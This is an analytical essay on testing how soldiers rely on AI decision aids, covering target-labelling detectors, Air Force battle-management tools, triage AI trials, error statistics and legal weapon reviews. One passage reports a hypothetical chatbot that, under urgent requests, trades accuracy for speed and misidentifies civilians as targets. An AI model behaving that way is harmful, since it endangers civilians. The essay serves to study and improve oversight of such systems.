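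The 24 participants worked with and without the aid, and its reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They then compared each participant's readiness to fire with what it should have been, given the aid's reliability and the consequences of each mistake. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately. The others had difficulty estimating the reliability, even after using the aid.

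Participants' trust in the aid was related to how reliable they believed it was, and their reliance on it was related to their trust, but belief and reliance were not strongly related to each other. Researchers therefore need to check whether a soldier's decisions change when the reliability figure in his briefing changes, not only whether he can repeat the figure.

Disclosing the error rate should also make a single error less damaging to trust. If the gunner already knows that the aid gets one label in five wrong, he learns almost nothing new from one wrong label. The cadets knew only that labels could be wrong, so a mistake on the second clip could reasonably have made them suspect that the aid was useless.

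But the true figure depends on who is in the area. Suppose 80 enemies and 20 friends with broken transponders trigger "unknown". A soldier who treats "unknown" as "enemy" is right 80% of the time. If the patrol enters a village where 60 civilians also trigger "unknown", he is right only 50% of the time (80 out of 160), although the device works as before. Bryant (2012), in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, raised a similar concern about systems that show soldiers where friendly forces are. Earlier studies had tested these systems without civilians, so he added civilians to his simulation.

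### When one figure covers easy and hard cases

A single figure can mislead even if the people in the area stay the same. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on feigned surrenders. As in the clips described earlier, each man who surrenders has either a radio or a pistol, and the aid labels the object when it appears. In a set of 100 clips, the results might look like this:

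| Type of clip | Clips | Right labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned surrender (pistol) | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Genuine surrender (radio) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Everything else | 80 | 67 | 84% |
| All clips | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The "everything else" clips make up most of the average. If they are mostly easy scenes, such as a man walking past with a rifle in plain view, the gunner hardly needs to know how reliable the aid is, because he can see the rifle. He needs the average when he can't make out what a man has taken from his belt, but it is least accurate for those scenes.

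The gunner knows only that the man had his hands up and that the aid showed "radio", so he can't tell whether the surrender is genuine or feigned. The aid shows "radio" in 15 of the surrender clips, correctly in nine genuine surrenders and wrongly in six feigned ones. A gunner who has heard that the aid is right 80% of the time would expect about three of those 15 men to have pistols, but six do.

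This also limits how a force can disclose reliability by type of case. "Right 40% of the time on feigned surrenders" is accurate but hard to use, because a gunner who knew that a surrender was feigned would not need the aid. The type has to be defined by something he can recognise, such as raised hands. A more useful briefing would be "When a man has had his hands up, the aid misses six pistols in ten."

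That should not make the gunner fire sooner, because nine of the 15 men labelled "radio" are surrendering and the law protects them. But he could keep watching the man's hands instead of relaxing when the label appears, and his colleagues could stay behind cover and order the man to stop. A bad briefing might teach gunners only that surrenders are dangerous, and they might then shoot people who are surrendering. To test this, researchers could give one group the overall figure and another the figure for raised hands, then compare how often each group shoots in genuine and feigned surrenders.

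The briefing should also give the aid's errors for each object rather than the share of its labels that are right. In these clips, "pistol" is right four times out of five. But suppose only ten surrenders in 1,000 are false. The aid would correctly label four of the ten pistols and wrongly label 99 of the 990 radios as pistols, so "pistol" would be right only about 4% of the time:

*4 / (4 + 99) ≈ 0.04*

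The aid would still miss six pistols in ten and mislabel one radio in ten. Those rates stay the same when false surrenders become rarer, as long as the scenes are otherwise similar. Commanders can combine the rates with what they know about the enemy's tactics.

A gunner can't remember a long table of error rates, so a force would have to choose a few types that matter. This is worth doing because many failures of real systems are systematic rather than random, which is why Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied 60 command teams in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*.

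The screen could also show the gunner a reminder of the pattern. In a later experiment that Bryant summarises, people told friends from enemies better when a graphic on the display faded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the label rather than separate. A detector that recognises raised hands could fade the word "radio" on anyone who has just had his hands up.

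### Inserting errors into a test

The usual way to prevent the order of clips from distorting a test is to shuffle them, as the Canberra researchers did. But shuffling leaves very few decisions from before the first error. If a session contains *k* wrong labels in random order, any given right label is equally likely to fall before the first of them, after the last, or in any of the gaps between. So:

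*share of right labels seen before any wrong one = 1 / (k + 1)*

The balanced design suggests that each cadet saw about four right and four wrong labels. On average, only a fifth of the right labels, or 0.8 per cadet (4 × 1/5), came before the first wrong one. If cadets did stop trusting the aid after its first mistake, the study mostly measured how they treated an aid they already distrusted.

Making the aid more accurate does not solve this. The 24-clip surrender test proposed earlier has 16 right labels and four wrong ones, and four-fifths of the right labels would still come after an error. A realistic error rate is still worth having because it gives participants a reason to use the aid. The rate should be realistic for each type of case, with more errors on the man at the belt than on the man with a rifle in plain view. But if a real detector is wrong only 2% of the time, about two-thirds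 of participants would see no error in a session of 20 labels (0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%). Researchers who want to study its errors would then need long sessions or many participants.

Researchers therefore also need a group that sees no errors before the final clip. In that clip, half the group could see the man with the camera labelled "rifle", and the other half could see him with no label. The difference in how many shoot him would measure harmful reliance among people whose trust the test had not damaged.

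Each participant provides only one such decision, so the test needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who shoot, it would need about 160 people in each half, or roughly four times as many as the whole cadet study. After the session, researchers should tell participants about the false label, so that nobody leaves believing the aid is never wrong.

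The group without errors also shows how much people change for other reasons, such as practice, boredom or tiredness. In this invented example, one group sees a wrong label on clip 6 and the other sees only right labels or none:

| Group | Helpful reliance, clips 1–5 | Helpful reliance, clips 7–20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw an error on clip 6 | 12 points | 4 points | −8 |
| Saw no error | 12 points | 9 points | −3 |

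The error accounts for five of the eight points lost, and the other three would have been lost anyway. Researchers who averaged the first group's results over the whole session would report about six points and conclude that the aid was of little use, when it had been twice as useful before its first mistake.

Researchers who analyse results by trial order should count the errors participants were shown, not the errors they noticed. Participants who notice errors are probably more careful than those who don't, and may have relied less on the aid from the start. Researchers control which errors they show, so they can make the comparison fair by randomising the order.

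The Canberra team could test this with its existing data if it kept a record of the clip order. Together, its 81 cadets should have made about 65 decisions with correct labels before seeing a wrong one, and about 260 afterwards. That is too few to detect a small effect, but it might be enough to show whether correct labels helped much more before the first wrong label than after it.

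## Whether test results carry over to operations

More participants and better-timed errors would give a more precise measure of what cadets do at a desk, but an army needs to know what a gunner will do when he is frightened, short of sleep, and controlling a loaded gun while a commander talks to him. Nobody can stage that safely, so researchers have to work out how much of a desk result would hold in operations.

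### What a laboratory leaves out

After a real shooting, investigators may never find out what the dead man was holding, and they can't replay the scene without the aid's label. In an experiment, the designers choose what the operator is looking at and whether a label appears. Kahn and colleagues, for example, knew the right answer for every aircraft they showed. Researchers can also show a false label on purpose, which a force could not do to a gunner on duty without risking somebody's life.

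Laboratory tests of decision aids leave out fear, which affects decisions to shoot. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 police officers respond to suspects on a video screen, some of whom had a gun and some of whom surrendered. When a small cannon could fire plastic bullets at the officers, they were more inclined to shoot and mistakenly shot more of the suspects who were surrendering. The officers had no decision aid, so the experiment doesn't show how fear affects reliance on one.

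Fear could change the result of a reliance test even if the label influenced a frightened gunner exactly as much as a calm one. Here are invented figures for how often gunners shoot a man holding a camera:

| | No label | False "rifle" label | Harmful reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| Frightened | 30% | 49% | 19 points |

In both rows, the label moves the gunner's criterion by about half a standard deviation. The effect in percentage points is larger in the second row because a frightened gunner is already closer to firing. A force that applied the laboratory's 12-point effect to combat would underestimate the harm by more than a third. A better estimate would combine the size of the shift measured in the laboratory with the error rate measured without labels in an exercise that resembles combat.

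That only works if fear leaves the shift unchanged, and it may not. A frightened gunner might rely on the label because he has no time to look properly, or he might not notice it. Real danger can also make people reject an aid because they think it will get them hurt, a reason nobody has when testing software at a desk. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot who switched off an AI assistant in his cockpit during tests for DARPA because he was convinced it would endanger him.

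Pressure from superiors can change what the aid recommends. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines officers who ask a chatbot to help analyse targets. Because they are in a hurry, they word their requests urgently, and the model then favours speed over accuracy and starts to misidentify civilians as targets. Testers might never see this, because people who know they are in a simulation may not write like officers under pressure.

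Researchers have several ways to study operators, and each would record something different about the gunner:

| Method | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How much he says he would trust a detector | Whether he would fire |
| Delegation trial | Whether he would let someone or something else decide for him | Whether he would catch a wrong label |
| Laboratory test | Whether a false label makes him more likely to fire | What fear and fatigue would change |
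| Exercise | How quickly and how well his crew works with the aid | Which mistakes the aid caused, unless researchers also run the scenes without it |
| Combat records | Whom he shot, if investigators can establish it | What he would have done without the aid |

### What officers say they would trust

Lushenko carried out his conjoint survey in October 2023. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he describes a convenience sample of nearly 100 senior officers, who gave him more than 800 ratings. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of that technology from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. These changes had the clearest effects:

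| Change in the imaginary technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |

The original scale had four steps from bottom to top. The drop for civilian deaths is therefore about one and a quarter steps, and the gain for maximum precision is less than half a step. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia also had it.

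Civilian deaths may have mattered most partly because Lushenko varied them so widely. They ranged from at most two to 200 or more, while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. If he had included a technology that was usually wrong, precision might have mattered more.

The officers also read how many civilians the technology would kill and then said how much they trusted it, whereas a gunner has to decide before he knows whether the aid's label is right. Their answers show what record an aid would need to win their approval, but not whether they would notice when an aid with that record made a mistake.

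It isn't clear which task the officers' answers apply to. Lushenko presents them as evidence about AI for strategic decisions in his journal article, but about working with machines on the battlefield in his article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that officers draw on similar considerations at both levels, but he did not test this by giving them a decision at each. He also acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

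In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future lieutenants at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. Surveying only senior officers would therefore give an army the wrong idea of how the people who work most directly with the technology feel about it.

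### Whom medics would let decide

DARPA's In the Moment programme measures trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, according to Turek (2024), who works at the agency. It uses this measure because an officer has to give something up to delegate a decision, but not to say that he trusts an aid. The programme focuses on triage, the sorting of casualties by who needs treatment first.

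DARPA and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials of this kind in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Colchester's 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers first recorded each participant's priorities in scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality. The priorities included, for example, whether participants would treat an injured attacker or the victim first, and whether they would favour somebody from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable.

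The participant then reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" and said whether he would delegate to that medic. The lead medic was an AI imitating a person whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants learned that it was an AI only after the exercise. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, so it is not yet publicly known whether matching priorities made people more willing to delegate.

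Hiding the AI keeps participants' opinions of machines from affecting their answers, which helps researchers isolate the effect of shared priorities. But a real force would have to tell medics that the system was software, and the trials can't show how many would then refuse to delegate to it.

An operator's willingness to delegate to a system is also poor evidence that the system deserves trust. The law rules out some answers in these scenarios, although Dstl describes them as having no correct answer. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment, and medics may not discriminate against the enemy's wounded. A medic who habitually put his own side first might trust an AI and delegate to it because it did the same.

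The trials could still provide evidence on whether results carry over. If the researchers recorded the same people's priorities at a desk and in virtual reality, they can check whether the desk answers predicted the virtual reality ones. A medic whose priorities changed from one setting to the other would probably change them again when treating real casualties.

### What crews do in an exercise

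The US Air Force has come closest to testing decision aids on a realistic job. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. Crews then use the tools in a simulated battle.

The Air Force reports large gains in speed. In April 2025, crews with the tools made decisions in about a seventh of the time on average (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). In that summer's exercise, which was about choosing a weapon for each target, the software took less than ten seconds, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). In September, the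 tools planned whole courses of action in less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

All three are press releases from the Air Force wing's own public affairs office, and the figures on quality need more care than those on speed. After the summer exercise, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software produced ten options to the crews' three, but that some of its options would not have worked. In his example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

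Henley reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. If a tool produced 6,000 options for 20 problems at the original rate, about 90 of the 300 options for each problem would be invalid. Even after the change, up to 30 could be. Getting hundreds of options in ten seconds is of little benefit to a commander if his staff then spend an hour finding the invalid ones.

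September's results look much better, with the best tools producing workable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. But this compares the best tools with typical human performance, and the typical tool may have done worse. The simulation also did not fully include the weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Henley does not report whether anyone checked the plans for weapons that can't see through cloud, so the 97% doesn't show that the developers had fixed the summer's problem.

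Practice could also account for part of the improvement in the exercises, the same flaw that spoiled the 2023 pilot in Canberra. In April, every crew worked without the tools first and then with them on similar scenarios. A captain in a May 2026 exercise said in a statement that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. He credited the software, but his team had also had a week to practise.

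That later exercise linked three tools in a chain. The first identified what was happening, the second matched weapons to it, and the third wrote the plan. Chaining makes mistakes more likely. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³). A battle manager who sees only the final plan may not be able to tell that the first tool misidentified the target.

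None of these accounts includes how often a crew accepted a bad option, which a study of reliance would need. In September, a lieutenant who was sceptical at first said her trust grew because some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. A record of whether she found the faulty 20% each time would be better evidence about reliance than the change in her trust.

The Air Force could plant known errors in the tools' output and count how many reach the final plan. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, it already changes the rules of engagement mid-scenario and plans future scenarios with no perfect answer. A plan that the old rules allowed but the new ones forbid would make a good planted error.

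### How little 300 clean trials prove

The Air Force's organisers also reported that they saw no hallucinations in September. Henley does not state how many outputs they checked, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is.

Suppose an aid labels *n* independent scenes without a single failure. Its true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

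*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3*. For a small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is close to *−p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 / n*

By the statistical rule of three, if an aid completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. An aid that fails in 1% of scenes would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a force used that aid on 1,000 people a day, it could expect about ten failures a day.

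One of Lushenko's officers wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Sixty trials without an error would support that claim, but a claim of 99.9% would take 3,000. The rule also applies to people. A gunner who judges all 12 clips correctly could still have an error rate of up to 22%, using the exact formula, so a short test can't certify him.

False surrenders make the problem much worse because they are rare. Suppose one surrender in 100 is false, and an aid correctly labels what every man is holding in 300 real surrenders. Only about three of those men will have had a pistol. Three successes leave an upper limit of 63% on the share of pistols the aid misses:

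*1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63*

The force would have to record about 30,000 surrenders in the field to observe 300 false ones, and some of those would kill its soldiers. It therefore has to stage them, which is a good reason to test in the laboratory. But 300 clips are not 300 independent trials if the same few actors repeat the same few movements. If the clips come from ten scripts and the aid always succeeds or always fails on a given script, the test contains only ten trials and the upper limit on the aid's failure rate is 26%.

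The limit also assumes that the failure rate stays the same after the test, and an enemy will try to raise it. Suppose the aid has passed 300 independent tests in which a man reaches for a pistol at his belt. The enemy then starts hiding pistols in slings, as if the men had broken their arms. The force has no trials of that tactic, so the aid might miss every one. If a fifth of false surrenders use the sling, the upper limit on the overall rate rises from 1% to about 21%:

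*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 21%*

If the sling works, the enemy will use it more often. Kwik points out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender can block only the ones he knows about. The enemy can also study the gunners. If the gunners relax whenever the screen shows "radio", the enemy may notice and start hiding pistols inside radios.

### Approval that can be withdrawn

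States have to decide whether to field an aid before they can know this. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Kwik writes that many people see this as a one-time check, typically just before a force adopts a weapon, although some states repeat it during development. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers decision aids, since an aid gives advice but doesn't fire a weapon.

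When states review a system again, it is usually because someone has modified it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires a new review if the environment, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed substantially. A new way of faking surrenders might count as such a change. But the directive was written for weapons that select targets themselves, so it is unclear whether it would apply to the gunner's detector.

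Kwik's main point is that a system can need a new review even when nothing about it has changed. He imagines drones that misidentify civilians as targets because of a pattern on their traditional clothes, but only from a particular angle. The fault was there from the start, but careful testing missed it. Over a month, several platoons have the same kind of accident. Most rules would not require a new review, because neither the drones nor the region has changed, only what people know about them.

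He therefore recommends that reviewers treat every approval as provisional, collect data on the system after it enters service and change the approval as soon as they learn something important. They could narrow the approval without withdrawing it, for example by forbidding the drones in regions where people wear those clothes, or by approving the gunner's detector for watching a road but not for judging surrenders.

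A formal review might take longer than the month in which the drones were killing people, so Kwik also wants commanders to share reports during an operation. If ten platoons each have one accident, each commander may put it down to bad luck. An officer who reads all ten reports can see that the victims were dressed alike, and can take the drones out of use without understanding the software.

There are good reasons to doubt that forces would do this well. Kwik concedes that present law probably doesn't require it, that it would be expensive, and that forces assessing a strike tend to check whether it achieved its aim rather than whom it killed. Field reports also depend on people who may share the aid's mistake. If a gunner believes the aid's false "rifle" label and shoots, he will report an armed man, and the error will go into the records as a success. A force would need independent investigations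 of civilian deaths to correct such errors.

Civilians are harmed when the force learns about faults this way, and some people will also object to it for that reason. But a single review before fielding leaves the same faults in the system, with nobody assigned to look for them afterwards.

### Measuring whether the operator is in control

These reviews mostly concern how the machine behaves, but an aid can also become more dangerous because its operators' behaviour changes. A gunner who checked every label in his first week may check none after six months. NATO researchers study this under the name "meaningful human control". Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes one research group's conclusion that control depends on people and organisations as well as technology, and needs attention throughout the system's life. The group identified 17 possible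 methods of ensuring control, from design guidelines to metrics.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether test results carry over to operations. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarizes a symposium with 180 participants from 28 countries, calls for "robust evaluation metrics" and discusses repeated testing of AI in operational environments. *Team Metrics (2024)*, a paper from that symposium on crews who control several drones, calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness to check that people are still overseeing the machines.

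How often an operator overrules the aid is easy to misread unless somebody knows which labels are wrong. Suppose a gunner overrules 2% of labels. If those are the only wrong labels, he is correcting every error, but if 20% of labels are wrong, he is missing at least nine errors out of ten.

Airports test screeners during real work by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. A force can't put false labels on people in front of a loaded gun, but it could show gunners a few recorded clips with known errors at the end of a shift, with the weapon disconnected. The gunners would be as tired as they are on duty and would have months of experience with the aid. But they would know the clips were a test, so the force would learn little about the effects of fear.

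### Finding a defect without proving safety

Tests are much better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. If an aid fails in 5% of a certain kind of scene, 60 independent trials have about a 95% chance of showing at least one failure:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95*

If the same 60 trials had produced no failures, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. A force should therefore be quicker to act on a bad result than to rely on a good one.

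A test's lack of realism also matters less when the result is bad. In the clear footage, the Canberra cadets shot the man with the camera about 70% of the time, even though they were sitting safely in a quiet room. Fear and fatigue are unlikely to make soldiers better at recognising an odd-looking camera. A real gunner might have a sharper screen, or a colleague on the radio who knows the man, so the 70% figure won't carry over to operations. But the result is enough evidence for an army to start training gunners on cameras that look like rifles.

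The cadets' apparent indifference to the labels is harder to apply to operations. The sample was small and the clips were artificial, and a gunner with two seconds to look might also follow a label that the cadets were able to ignore. The lack of a clear effect in Canberra is therefore a weak reason to field a detector without further tests.

Developers can also learn from a single failure without estimating how common it is. When the Air Force's software proposed an infrared weapon under cloud, developers could see without running 300 trials that the software had to account for the weather.
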